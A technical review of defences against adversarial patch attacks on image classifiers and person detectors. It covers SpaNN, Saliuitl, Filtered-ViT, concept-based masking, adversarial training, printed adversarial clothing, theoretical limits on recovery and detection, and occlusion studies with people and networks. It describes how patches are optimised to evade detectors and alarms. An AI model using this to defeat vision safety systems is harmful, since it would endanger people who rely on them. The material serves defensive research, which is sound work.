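PATCHCURE returned more correct labels, but it could not certify any that it had recovered from a successful attack, so its 12.8% comes entirely from images on which the patch had failed. The better defence depends on whether the user can act on a certificate, for example by letting a machine proceed only when it has one. *MRCert* also certifies fewer clean images against 32-pixel patches (39.5%, compared with PATCHCURE's 53.4%), although their clean accuracy is nearly equal. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, similar to the time PatchCleanser takes.

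*MRCert* assumes that every image is either clean or contains one square patch of limited size. Its appendix extends the method to several patches, but the defender still has to set a maximum number. A patch like DorPatch could therefore cause an error at the first step. With the same network and masks as in He and colleagues' test, the 49.8% of attacked images that kept a wrong label under every pair of masks would also keep it under *MRCert*. Some might keep it under a third mask too and receive a certificate, because 38.1% of the attacked images kept a wrong label under every pair of 102-pixel masks, which can hide up to 41% of the image, while three 69-pixel masks can hide at most 28%.

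## Defences that do not fix the number or size of patches

*MRCert* and PatchCleanser can handle several patches only if the defender sets a maximum number in advance. Some recent defences give up the guarantee and need no such limit. They search the whole image for signs of an attack and treat every suspicious region. Most tests of these defences have used one to four patches that together cover 1 to 5% of the image, so the evidence that they can handle several patches is much stronger than the evidence that they can handle large ones.

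### An alarm with many thresholds

A patch usually causes strong activity in the first layers of a network. Older detectors compare this activity with a fixed threshold, and an attacker who knows the threshold can design a patch that looks normal at that level. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, use 20 thresholds and examine how the pattern of activity changes from one to the next:

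1. Run the image through the network's first convolutional layer and add up its channels, which gives a single map M of activity.
2. For each β = 0, 0.05, …, 0.95, mark every position where M is at least β × max(M).
3. Group neighbouring marked positions into clusters, and ignore groups of fewer than four.
4. Record the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in the same cluster, and how much this distance varies between clusters.
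5. Pass the resulting 80 numbers to a small neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1. A high score raises the alarm.

The number of pieces matters little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the strongest activity in a clean photograph is 4 and ordinary edges reach 2. At β = 0.5, positions with at least half the maximum activity are marked, so the edges are marked. If a patch raises the maximum to 10, the edges reach only 0.2 of it, and only the patch is marked. The whole curve of marked positions shifts towards lower thresholds, whether the strong activity comes from one place or four.

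The amount of computation SpaNN needs doesn't depend on the number of pieces either. It clusters the map once for each threshold, or 20 times per image, whereas PatchCleanser needs many more predictions for each additional piece.

The table shows how often four detectors correctly distinguished clean ImageNet photographs from successfully attacked ones. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would score about 50%. NAPGuard is a network trained to find patches. Themis slides a single window over the activity map and checks whether covering a suspicious area changes the label.

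| Detector | One piece | Two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Themis was the best detector when the attack used one piece, but was close to guessing when it used four. Covering one piece often leaves the label unchanged because the other pieces still work, so Themis misses the attack. SpaNN's accuracy hardly changed, although its designers had trained it only on images with one piece. A version of SpaNN trained on random numbers instead of attacked images reached 94.8% to 95.9% accuracy with 50 thresholds.

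The total area stayed at 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the image, however many pieces there were, so the test isolates the effect of splitting a patch. Splitting also helped the attacker when there was no defence. One piece fooled the ResNet-50 on 89.6% of the images, two on 94.3% and four on 98.5%. In another test, with a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, Byrd Victorica and colleagues report that SpaNN still performed well.

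An accuracy of 97% may not be enough for an alarm in daily use. Suppose SpaNN wrongly flags 3% of clean images and misses 3% of attacked ones. If one image in 1,000 contained a patch, about 30 of every 31 alarms would be false.

### Repairing what the alarm finds

SpaNN only detects attacks. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, in *Saliuitl* (2025), add a second stage that tries to recover the label:

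1. Run an alarm like SpaNN's. If it stays silent, return the network's label.
2. Otherwise, start with the highest threshold. Mark the clusters of activity above it and repaint the parts of the image that feed into them, using the surrounding pixels.
3. Classify the repainted image. If the label has changed, return the new one.
4. If not, lower the threshold and repaint a larger area. Stop once this area would reach half of the image.

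Running the slower second stage only after an alarm saves time on clean images and avoids changing them unnecessarily. If the alarm wrongly flags a clean photograph, the defence repaints more and more of it until the label changes, then accepts the new label, which is wrong. Accepting the first new label can also fail on an attacked image, because hiding only some pieces of a patch may replace one wrong label with another.

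The next table gives two percentages for each test on ImageNet. The first is the share of successfully attacked images for which the defence restored the right label. The second is the share of the corresponding clean images for which it lost the right label. NutNet uses a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary image content, and masks whatever the network reproduces badly. Sharma and colleagues' defence masks high-contrast blocks.

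| Defence | One piece | Two pieces | Four pieces | One triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | 88.7 / 0.7 | 85.4 / 0.6 | 84.4 / 0.9 | 50.7 / 6.1 |
| NutNet | 90.9 / 6.8 | 90.9 / 9.2 | 90.4 / 9.0 | 50.2 / 26.3 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 91.5 / 5.1 | 83.1 / 4.5 | 82.6 / 19.3 | 34.2 / 18.4 |
| SAC | 86.7 / 0.1 | 18.1 / 0.1 | 14.3 / 0.1 | 37.0 / 0.3 |
| Themis | 92.9 / 0.4 | 17.9 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 0.7 | 44.2 / 5.0 |
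| PatchCleanser | 59.5 / 57.2 | 9.9 / 9.5 | 6.3 / 6.4 | 19.6 / 19.7 |

Saliuitl lost only about 4 percentage points when the number of pieces rose from one to four, while SAC and Themis lost more than 70. NutNet recovered more labels than Saliuitl in all three tests with square pieces, but it also spoiled 7 to 9% of the clean images, which is a serious drawback for a camera that rarely sees a patch.

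The figures are somewhat optimistic for every defence except perhaps PatchCleanser, because Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried many settings for each method and reported the best one for each column. For Saliuitl, they tried 100 alarm thresholds. A defender who doesn't know how many pieces to expect has to choose one setting for all the columns.

PatchCleanser's row is hard to believe because it implies that the defence spoiled 57% of the clean labels in the one-piece test, whereas Xiang and colleagues measured a loss of about one percentage point with a vision transformer. The network may not have been trained to tolerate masks, but that alone would hardly explain the gap.

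Triangular patches were difficult for every defence. The researchers made them by enlarging a square patch and cutting away half of it, without adjusting the contents. Only 8.9% of these attacks succeeded, so the triangle column describes an unusual group of images. An attacker who designed a triangular patch from the start would probably succeed more often.

*Saliuitl* also tests perfect repair by replacing each repainted area with the original pixels. Recovery rose from 88.7% to 93.3% for one piece and from 84.4% to 91.7% for four. Imperfect repair therefore lowered recovery more with four pieces, even though each gap was smaller and should have been easier to fill.

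A likely reason is that the defence repaints a margin around each piece. In a ResNet-50, each position in the activity map that Saliuitl uses depends on a square of 11 by 11 pixels. Repainting every such square that touches a piece can add up to 10 pixels on each side. The table shows the largest area that could be repainted on a 224-pixel image if the pieces are far enough apart.

| Patch | Patch share | Area repainted |
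|---|---|---|
| One 32-pixel square | 2% | up to 5% |
| Four 16-pixel squares | 2% | up to 10% |
| Thirty 7-pixel squares | 3% | up to 44% |

The last row resembles DorPatch, He and colleagues' patch of scattered pieces that survives masking. At 3% of the image, such a patch could bring Saliuitl close to its limit of half the image. At 12%, with pieces of the same size spread evenly, the margins would overlap and cover nearly the whole image, so the defence would have to stop before repainting every piece. A single square could cover about 38% of the image before its margin reached the same limit. Saliuitl does not assume a fixed number of pieces, but it depends on them being few or close together. The published tests on classifiers use at most four pieces.

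### A median filter in front of the voters

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) keeps the voting scheme of the smoothed vision transformer and adds a filter that cleans the image before the vote. The filter replaces each pixel with the median colour of its neighbourhood, on which a few extreme pixels have little influence. Neighbours count for more if they are close, similar in colour, or important to the network. The filter uses windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and blends the three results, giving most weight to the window whose pixels are most alike.

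The table gives what Khanal and colleagues call robust and clean accuracy on ImageNet, for their defence and for a smoothed vision transformer without the filter.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust | Smoothed, robust | Filtered-ViT, "clean" | Smoothed, "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Two of 1% | 51.9% | 42.5% | 84.2% | 76.6% |
| Three of 1% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 82.5% | 71.3% |
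| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| One of 2% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 77.4% | 74.3% |
| One of 3% | 40.2% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 67.5% | 64.7% |

The filter raised robust accuracy by 15 points against four patches of 1%, but by only 1.4 points against one patch of 4%. The filter's 7-pixel window helps to explain the difference. A 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide, and a 4% patch about 45. A patch in a corner of the image borders clean pixels on only two sides, so windows centred on patch pixels include clean ones for only about 25% of the smaller patch and 13% of the larger one. In the rest of the patch, the filter replaces each pixel with a median of other patch pixels, which can smooth the patch but not remove it.

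Khanal and colleagues' tests favour the defence by always placing the patches in the corners of the image, where they do less harm to the vote than elsewhere. With Salman and colleagues' 19-pixel bands, a 23-pixel patch can affect 41 of the 224 votes. Four such patches in the corners can affect only 64, because the upper and lower patches share the same columns and the bands wrap around from the right edge to the left. Four patches placed side by side with gaps between them could affect 164, which is too many for a certificate.

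The measure of robust accuracy is also lenient when an image has several patches. It counts an image only if the correct label leads by more than 2Δ votes, but the formula for Δ assumes a single patch. With the same bands, the required lead is more than 82 votes for a 1% patch and 126 for a 4% patch. If Khanal and colleagues used this formula unchanged for four 1% patches, they required a lead of 82 when even the corner arrangement needs 128. The 46.3% is therefore not a certified accuracy for four patches, and part of the difference between 46.3% and 36.7% may come from the counting rule.

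The clean accuracies are even harder to interpret. Khanal and colleagues define clean accuracy on images without patches, so it should be the same in every row, but it falls from 85.1% to 67.5%. The 85.1% also exceeds the 84.8% that Xiang and colleagues measured for an undefended vision transformer on whole images. These columns may show ordinary majority votes on attacked images, with no required lead. If so, they would be robust accuracies in the usual sense, and Filtered-ViT would have kept 79.8% under this attack.

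That attack was LaVAN, which computes patches without accounting for the filter. An adaptive attacker could probably easily include the filter in this computation, because every step of the filter is a smooth average. The attacker could then search for patches whose effect survives smoothing.

### Blurring the most influential concepts

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) looks for the patch in the activity of the network's later layers. It uses CRAFT, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions, to split the activity for each class into a few recurring patterns, or concepts. In dog photographs, one concept might respond to ears and another to fur. CRAFT then ranks the concepts by how much they affect the label. The defence takes the two most influential concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is strongest. If a patch has produced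 the label, it should lie mostly in the blurred areas.

The researchers compared this defence with PatchCleanser on ImageNette, using a ResNet-50. They measured accuracy under attack only on images where the patch had fooled the undefended network.

| Defence | No patch | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |

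The defence does not require the patch size to be specified, but it limits the area it can blur. With two concepts at 5% each, it can blur at most 10% of the image. With 1% per concept, accuracy against a 3% patch fell to 52.1%, so a patch that exceeds the limit is likely to still fool the classifier. Raising the limit to 20% lowered clean accuracy only to 95.6%. Higher limits might therefore be acceptable on this easy dataset, but Mehrotra and colleagues tested no patches above 3%.

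Separate pieces could cause trouble sooner. In the researchers' tests, blurring 1% and 2% per concept gave almost identical results, as did 3% and 4%, and so on up to 10%. This would fit concept maps with a 7 by 7 grid, as in the last layers of a ResNet-50, where each cell covers about 2% of the image. The defence would then blur about three cells per concept, or six in all, but thirty scattered pieces would lie in far more.

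The comparison with PatchCleanser is also less favourable to concept-based masking than it looks. The researchers reduced PatchCleanser's masks from six positions along each axis to three, which makes each mask larger and hides more of the object. With six positions and a network trained on masked images, Xiang and colleagues certified 95.6% of ImageNette images against any square patch covering 2% of the image, while concept-based masking reached 96.0% against one attack that was not adapted to the defence. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of 96.9% in this comparison is another reason to doubt the very low figure in the *Saliuitl* tests.

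SuperPure (Khalili and colleagues) is the only defence in this group with a known result against DorPatch, and it did far better than PatchCleanser. It cleans the image with a super-resolution network, which normally adds detail to blurred pictures. DorPatch was designed to withstand masking, so a patch designed to withstand this kind of cleaning might be more effective against SuperPure.

### Training on attacked images

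Adversarial training leaves the image alone and changes the network. In the notation used for threat models, it looks for the network F with the smallest value of

average over training images (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of loss(F(x′), y) ],

where A(x) contains every image the attacker can produce from x, and the loss is high when F gives the right label y a low probability. No one can compute the maximum exactly, so each training step uses the worst patch that a short attack finds.

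The network learns only from the patches in A(x). Separate pieces can be arranged in so many ways that training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. If A(x) contains only single squares, the formula does not reward the network for resisting other arrangements. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that their network trained on compact squares had almost no protection against large scattered patches. Their attack was adaptive because they computed those patches on the trained network itself.

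Training on small changes to every pixel requires no assumption about where a patch will appear. A network trained this way did better in tests by He and colleagues, but its protection also weakened as the patches grew.

SpaNN's detector was also trained on single patches, yet it detected four pieces as reliably as one. Its only input is 80 numbers that summarise the activity map without positions, so four pieces can produce numbers similar to those for one. An adversarially trained classifier has to recognise the object from the image itself, and training on one arrangement of patches may help little against another.

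### What the adaptive tests covered

None of the defences covered here that filter or repair the image for a classifier has a published result against an adaptive attack that uses several separate patches to fool the classifier. The table lists what each defence was tested on.

| Defence | Most pieces, on a classifier | Largest share, on a classifier | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 4 | 5% | One patch, on an object detector |
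| Saliuitl | 4 | 2% | One patch, on an object detector |
| Filtered-ViT | 4 | 4% | None |
| Concept-based masking | 1 | 3% | None; left to future work |

A patch attack on an object detector typically makes a person disappear from the output. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used a detector called YOLOv2 and trained patches to minimise

(1 − γ) × L + γ × D,

where L is low when the patch hides people, D is SpaNN's attack score, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm. They tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and trained five patches for each. As γ rose, the patches set off the alarm less often, but they also hid fewer people, and this second effect was stronger. The researchers concluded that SpaNN is robust. Saliuitl went through the same kind of test with a similar outcome.

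This is weaker evidence than it seems. SpaNN marks each position as above or below a threshold and then counts clusters, so most small changes to a pixel leave D unchanged, while a few change it abruptly. The attack may have failed because it had no useful gradient to follow, and the description of the test doesn't mention a substitute for one. The threshold in local gradient smoothing caused attackers the same difficulty until Chiang and colleagues got around it.

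The SpaNN test also reports separately how often a patch hid people and how often it set off the alarm. An attacker needs a patch that hides people without setting off the alarm, and readers can't work out from these two rates how often that happened.

Results on detectors also do not carry over directly to classifiers. Saliuitl recovered 88.7% of the successful one-piece attacks on the ImageNet classifier, but 54.0% of those on a detector tested on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes. The patches and the definitions of success differ too much to predict from detector results how an adaptive attack would affect either defence on a classifier.

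### Larger patches on people

The clearest evidence about size also comes from object detectors. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested Feature Norm Clipping, which limits the strength of activity at any point in the network and does not use the patch's size. They placed a square patch on each person and gradually enlarged it to 1.5 times its original width, or 2.25 times its area. If a person's bounding box is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the patch grew from about 12% of the box to 26%.

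Average precision is a score from 0 to 100% that rewards a detector for finding people and penalises false detections. At the original patch size, the defended detector scored above 53% against every patch, including an adaptive one, while the undefended detector scored 37.3%. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide, the adaptive attack eliminated the defence's benefit. Against patches not designed to defeat the defence, the score stayed above 60% at every size, so a test without an adaptive attack would have suggested that size made little difference.

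The larger patches worked better because they covered more of the person. Zhang and colleagues used the same 300 by 300 grid of colours for every patch and only stretched it, so a larger patch did not give the attacker more values to choose.

Carrying a huge board would look odd, so the researchers used clothing with a printed pattern instead. In simulations with the Faster R-CNN detector, they compared random patterns with adversarial ones. The attacks on the two defended detectors in the table were adaptive.

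| Detector | Random pattern | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.5% | 0.03% |
| Adversarially trained on faint changes | 93.7% | 6.0% |
| Feature Norm Clipping | 89.1% | 0.9% |

Adversarial training helped a little more than clipping, but neither left a usable detector.

The researchers then designed one pattern against several defended detectors at once, printed it on cloth, and had a shirt and trousers made from it. Two people wore the outfit and turned in circles in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96.1% of the frames. Nine detectors with defences, including local gradient smoothing, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard, each missed them in at least 64.8%. An attacker may therefore not need to know which defence is in use if one design can defeat all the likely ones. The test involved only two wearers and did not directly test a classifier, which labels the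 whole image.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that large patches were easier to locate but did more damage. Locating a patch solves only part of the problem when the patch covers most of the object. Even if a defence removed an adversarial outfit perfectly, the detector would be left with little more than the wearer's head, hands and shoes.

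## How much of an image can be replaced before no defence can work

Every defence has a logical limit and a practical one. An attacker who can replace enough pixels can turn a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog into the same image, and no defence can label that image correctly in both cases. The practical limit is reached when the unchanged pixels no longer show what the object is, which for most photographs happens before the logical limit is reached.

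### One image with two correct labels

Let x be a photograph of a cat and y a photograph of a dog, both of the same size. Consider four premises:

1. The defence D always gives the same output for the same pixels.
2. The attacker may repaint region p of the cat photograph, or region q of the dog photograph.
3. Together, p and q contain every pixel at which the two photographs differ.
4. D has a recovery certificate for both, so it returns "cat" for everything in A(x) and "dog" for everything in A(y).

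The premises cannot all be true. Suppose a composite image z shows the dog photograph inside p and the cat photograph everywhere else. It differs from x only inside p, so it belongs to A(x) and D must return "cat". It matches y inside p, and by the third premise, any pixel outside p where it differs from y lies in q. So z also belongs to A(y), and D must return "dog" for the same image.

A defence that makes random choices does not satisfy the first premise, but it gains little. Its chances of answering "cat" and "dog" for z add up to at most 100%, so it gives at least one of the two photographs the right label no more than half of the time.

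If the attacker may replace any half of the pixels, p can be the left half of the image and q the right half, so the argument applies to every pair of images. Every image a defence certifies must then have the same label. For example, a defence that always answers "cat" would certify every image of a cat and no others. On a test set with the same number of images in each class, certified accuracy is therefore at most 0.1% for ImageNet and 10% for CIFAR-10.

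Replacing less than half of an image is enough to defeat any defence when two images from different classes already share some pixels. An attacker who can change any r pixels can turn both images into the same composite if they differ in at most 2r pixels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows an MNIST "3" that becomes a "5" when 20 of its 784 pixels change. No classifier can protect both digits against 10 changed pixels, or 1.3% of the image. A classifier that protects the "3" against 13 changed pixels, the median for Box-NN, can protect the "5" against at most six.

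### What contiguity changes

This argument largely does not apply to a single square patch. A square smaller than the image can contain at most one of the image's four corners. Two such squares leave at least two corners uncovered, so p and q can never cover the whole image. This holds for a square 157 pixels wide, which covers 49% of a 224-pixel-wide square image, and even for one 223 pixels wide.

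The escape works only if the uncovered pixels differ between the two images. Two 157-pixel squares in opposite corners leave two areas of 67 by 67 pixels uncovered, or 18% of the image. If a cat and a dog are photographed in front of the same white studio wall and those two areas show only wall, both photos can be turned into the same composite.

Two separate square patches can also make defence impossible. Suppose the image is divided into quarters of 112 by 112 pixels. The attacker can replace the top left and bottom right quarters of the cat photograph with those of the dog photograph, or replace the other two quarters of the dog photograph with those of the cat photograph. Both produce the same composite, so a defence cannot tell which photograph was the original. One rectangle covering half of the image has the same effect.

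Splitting the patch therefore lowers the logical limit from almost the whole image to half of it. For two photographs that differ at every pixel, the limit can't go below half, because two regions that each cover less than half the image leave some pixels uncovered, and the photographs still differ there. The scattered patches of He and colleagues covered at most 12% of the image, so this limit does not explain why PatchCleanser failed against them, and a better defence could exist.

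### Why an alarm tolerates more

A detector that receives the composite can raise an alarm instead of labelling it a cat or a dog. This satisfies both guarantees, since neither photograph gets a wrong label. The guarantees conflict only if the attacker can turn the cat photograph completely into the dog photograph. The detector would then have to accept the image as a clean photograph of a dog, but also avoid labelling it a dog because it could be an altered photograph of a cat.

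Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits 0000 for "cat" and 1111 for "dog". A receiver who gets 0001 can assume one error and read "cat". A receiver who gets 0011 knows something went wrong but can't tell which word the sender meant. Three errors can turn 0000 into 0111, which is still not a valid word, but a receiver who tried to correct it would read "dog". The code can therefore detect up to three errors but correct only one.

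The table gives the smallest patches for which the contradiction arises when two photographs differ at every pixel.

| Attacker may repaint | Recovery fails at | Detection fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixels | 50% of the image | The whole image |
| One rectangle | 50% | The whole image |
| One square | The whole image | The whole image |
| Two equal squares | Two of 25% each | Squares as large as the image |

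These limits for patches follow from the definitions. The closest published result is in Tramèr (2021). *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be converted into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, and vice versa. The theorem holds for any measure of distance between images, including the number of changed pixels. To classify an image that the detector rejects, the converted defence searches within ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts and returns that image's label. This search is far too slow to use, but the theorem is useful for checking claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

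This theorem does not apply directly to a single square patch, because two small squares do not combine into one larger square. The proof still works if we count patches instead of measuring distance. Suppose a detector has a guarantee against two patches. A defence can then recover from one patch by repainting each permitted region of the attacked image in turn, in every possible way, and returning the label of any result the detector accepts. One result is the clean original, and the others differ from it in at most two regions, so the label of any accepted result is right. In principle, detecting two patches is therefore as hard as recovering from one. No published version of this argument for patches seems to exist.

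### Why published impossibility results do not settle the question

Some theorems appear to set a much lower limit. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) considers all possible images of n by n pixels and proves that, for any classifier, changing on the order of n pixels is enough to alter the class of most "interesting" images. In a large image, n is a tiny share of the n² pixels.

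However, nearly all possible images are noise, and only a tiny fraction are photographs. Pal and colleagues point out that people classify photographs correctly after small changes, so such general theorems do not necessarily apply to photographs. Their theorem on when robust classifiers exist shows that if the classes are more than 2r pixels apart, a classifier can withstand r changed pixels on almost all images. This is the same factor of two as in the argument about the cat and the dog.

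How much a classifier can withstand also depends on the image. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) proves that for black-and-white images of d pixels and m classes, there is a classifier for which each class contains an image that withstands

d/4 − √(2d log m)/2

flipped pixels. With 50,176 pixels and 1,000 classes, that is about 24% of the image. A quarter is what the composite argument would suggest, since two random black-and-white images differ in about half of their pixels. But the guarantee covers only the most robust image in each class. For a random image and two classes, the paper proves an average of √d/8, or 28 pixels.

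Ambiguous images lower the limit further. Even an ideal classifier makes some errors when one image fits several labels, and statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that this minimum rises when a classifier must also keep the same label throughout a neighbourhood of each image.

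### What people recognise when part of an object is hidden

An attacker can always fill the patch with plain grey. The grey contains no information about the pixels it replaced, so the defence has to identify the object from the rest of the image. No defence can therefore be more accurate than the best possible classifier would be with the same part of the image hidden. Nobody knows how accurate that classifier would be, but human accuracy on such images gives an estimate.

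Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, asked 20 people to label objects from 23 classes. The images were cropped from videos, often with other things in front of the objects. They excluded the two weakest participants and compared the remaining answers with those of 14 versions of neural networks. The best network was a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer.

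| Share of the object hidden | People | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Up to 50% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| More than 50% | 80.0% | 77.2% |

People remained right four times out of five with most of the object hidden, and the network was only about three points behind.

Easier tasks give higher scores. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted two to four unrelated objects over pictures of five kinds of vehicle, hiding 60 to 80% of the vehicle in 77% of the pictures. People with unlimited time scored 93.3%, while three convolutional networks of that period scored 50 to 63%. However, the researchers excluded about a fifth of the human answers for matching none of the five vehicles or more than one. Counting all of those as errors would lower the human score to 73%.

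Viewing time also matters. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) showed 165 people two pictures for 150 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained the same kind of object. Accuracy was 93.0% when both pictures were complete. Black stripes across the first picture, at an occlusion factor of 0.5, lowered it to 87.4%, and stripes in a colour from the surrounding scene lowered it to 85.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so the stripes removed about 13% and 17% of the margin above chance.

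### What networks recognise

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some at random. It compared DeiT, a family of vision transformers, with the convolutional network ResNet-50 on these images.

| Share of the image hidden | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 0.1% |
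| 80% | about 60% | 0% |
| 90% | 37% | – |

The largest DeiT scored 81.7% on complete photographs and lost only six points when half of the image was missing. Even when only 25% was missing, ResNet-50's internal representation of the image had a correlation of just 0.32 with its representation of the complete photograph, compared with 0.90 for the transformer.

The transformer had the same pixels, so missing information cannot be the main reason ResNet-50 failed. In another test, the researchers shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel image. The whole object was still there, but ResNet-50 classified 5.4% of the images correctly, while a DeiT of similar size classified 62.9% correctly. Large black areas cause errors in a network that was not trained on them. PatchCleanser's designers avoided this problem by training on masked images.

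These scores are averages over random positions, whereas an attacker would cover the most informative part of the image. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues note that half of the information about the object may lie in 10% of the pixels. A defence against a patch covering half of the image would therefore score below 75.5% with this network, even if it located the patch perfectly.

A defence would do worse if it did not locate the patch. When black boxes hid more than half of the object, one version of DeiT in Kassaw and colleagues' tests still labelled 76.6% of the images correctly. Replacing the black with a non-adversarial zebra print reduced this to 41.1%. The same change lowered the Swin transformer's accuracy by only about three percentage points.

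Newer networks probably tolerate having more of an image replaced. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Herzog and Schrimpf, 2025) tested 50 people and more than 1,000 models on objects reduced to fragments of their outlines. People stayed accurate with few fragments, while most models scored barely above chance. Models approached human accuracy only when trained on about 5 billion images.

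### One block or scattered pieces

Scattered occlusion often lowers accuracy more than a single block covering the same fraction of the image, even when the occlusion isn't adversarial. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that match images to text descriptions on 18 kinds of vehicle. One network's accuracy was 81.0% on complete images. With about 80% of the image hidden, its accuracy was 59% when the occlusion was six vertical grey bars and 21% when it was thin grey streaks that imitated rain.

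They also averaged the accuracy over all levels of coverage, with 0 to 100% of the image hidden, and divided it by the accuracy on complete images. A single grey area growing from one side scored 78.8%, and grey dots imitating snow scored 60.4%. The type of network hardly mattered for the single area, but with snow a vision transformer scored 60.0% and a convolutional network of similar size scored 38.2%.

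Kassaw and colleagues found that people and the Swin transformer did almost equally well when a solid box hid much of the object, but people did clearly better when a grid of lines hid the same share. Only five people took part in this test. The network did worse when the covering squares were 1 to 4 pixels than when they were 8 or 16. The researchers suggest that small pieces spoil many of the tokens from which a transformer builds its description of the image, while large pieces remove some tokens and leave the others intact.

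A patch like DorPatch, if split into thirty pieces of 7 by 7 pixels, would cover 3% of a photograph. Each piece can overlap four of a transformer's tokens, which are 16 by 16 pixels, so together the pieces could touch 120 of the 196 tokens. A defence that blanked every piece exactly might still leave the transformer with damaged input.

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues found that transformers lost much of their advantage when the hidden blocks were each a quarter of the image's width and together covered most of the image. They suspect that hiding such large blocks removes every clue to the object, in which case better training would not help.

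### A patch that covers the whole object

If the patch hides the entire object, only the background remains. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) blacked out the rectangle around the object in ImageNet photographs and merged the 1,000 classes into 127. People named the right class in 18.4% of cases. A network trained only on such backgrounds scored 41.7%, perhaps partly because the black rectangle revealed the object's size and proportions. With all 1,000 classes, it scored 14.4%, while a network trained on complete photographs scored 3.8% on the same backgrounds.

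Scores on masked images therefore need a baseline. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three small models that answer questions about pictures got 34 to 38% of the benchmark questions right without receiving any picture. Similarly, a defence that returns the right label when a patch covers the whole object may have guessed it from the background.

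Where the background is always the same, a defence cannot use it to guess the object, and the logical limit drops sharply. For example, a fixed camera might photograph objects on an otherwise empty conveyor belt, each inside the same square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 25% of the image. Two photographs can then differ only inside that square, so an attacker with a patch of this size can turn a picture of one object into a clean picture of another. This defeats both recovery and detection. Two squares of 56 by 56 pixels, which together cover only 12.5% of the image, are enough to defeat recovery.

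### The correct label under a large patch

Certified accuracy assumes that a patch never changes the correct label. If x shows a cat, "cat" counts as the correct label for every image in A(x). This assumption is reasonable for a small sticker but less so for a large one.

| What the patch does | Label in a standard test | What a person would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| Covers a small part of the cat | Cat | Cat |
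| Covers the whole cat in plain grey | Cat | Impossible to tell |
| Covers the whole cat with a clear picture of a dog | Cat | Dog |
| Shows a clear picture of a dog beside the cat | Cat | Both |

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues defined the correct label as the one people would give, and added a category for images that nobody could label. They looked for small changes that make people give an image a different label. In 55 of 100 attempts that changed few pixels, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit.

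A certificate can force a classifier to get such images wrong. The researchers tested an MNIST classifier whose certified accuracy was 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits the researchers altered by hand within this limit. It kept the original label, as its certificate required, although people saw a different digit. The researchers also show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. A classifier certified against a patch of that size would still have to label the photograph "goldfinch".

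An attacker who can replace this much of the image doesn't need an adversarial pattern, because an ordinary picture of a pineapple is enough to fool the classifier. A defence that searches for unusual texture or activity would not be triggered by it.

When both objects remain visible, the correct label depends on which one is meant to be named. Zhu, Tang and colleagues drew a red box around the vehicle, and Kassaw and colleagues put a cross at the centre of each picture, to show people which object to name, but a classifier gets no such hint. Knowing which object is in front might help, but in *Beyond the Visible* (2025), the best of 22 models that handle both images and text scored 27.4 points below people at judging how objects hide one another.

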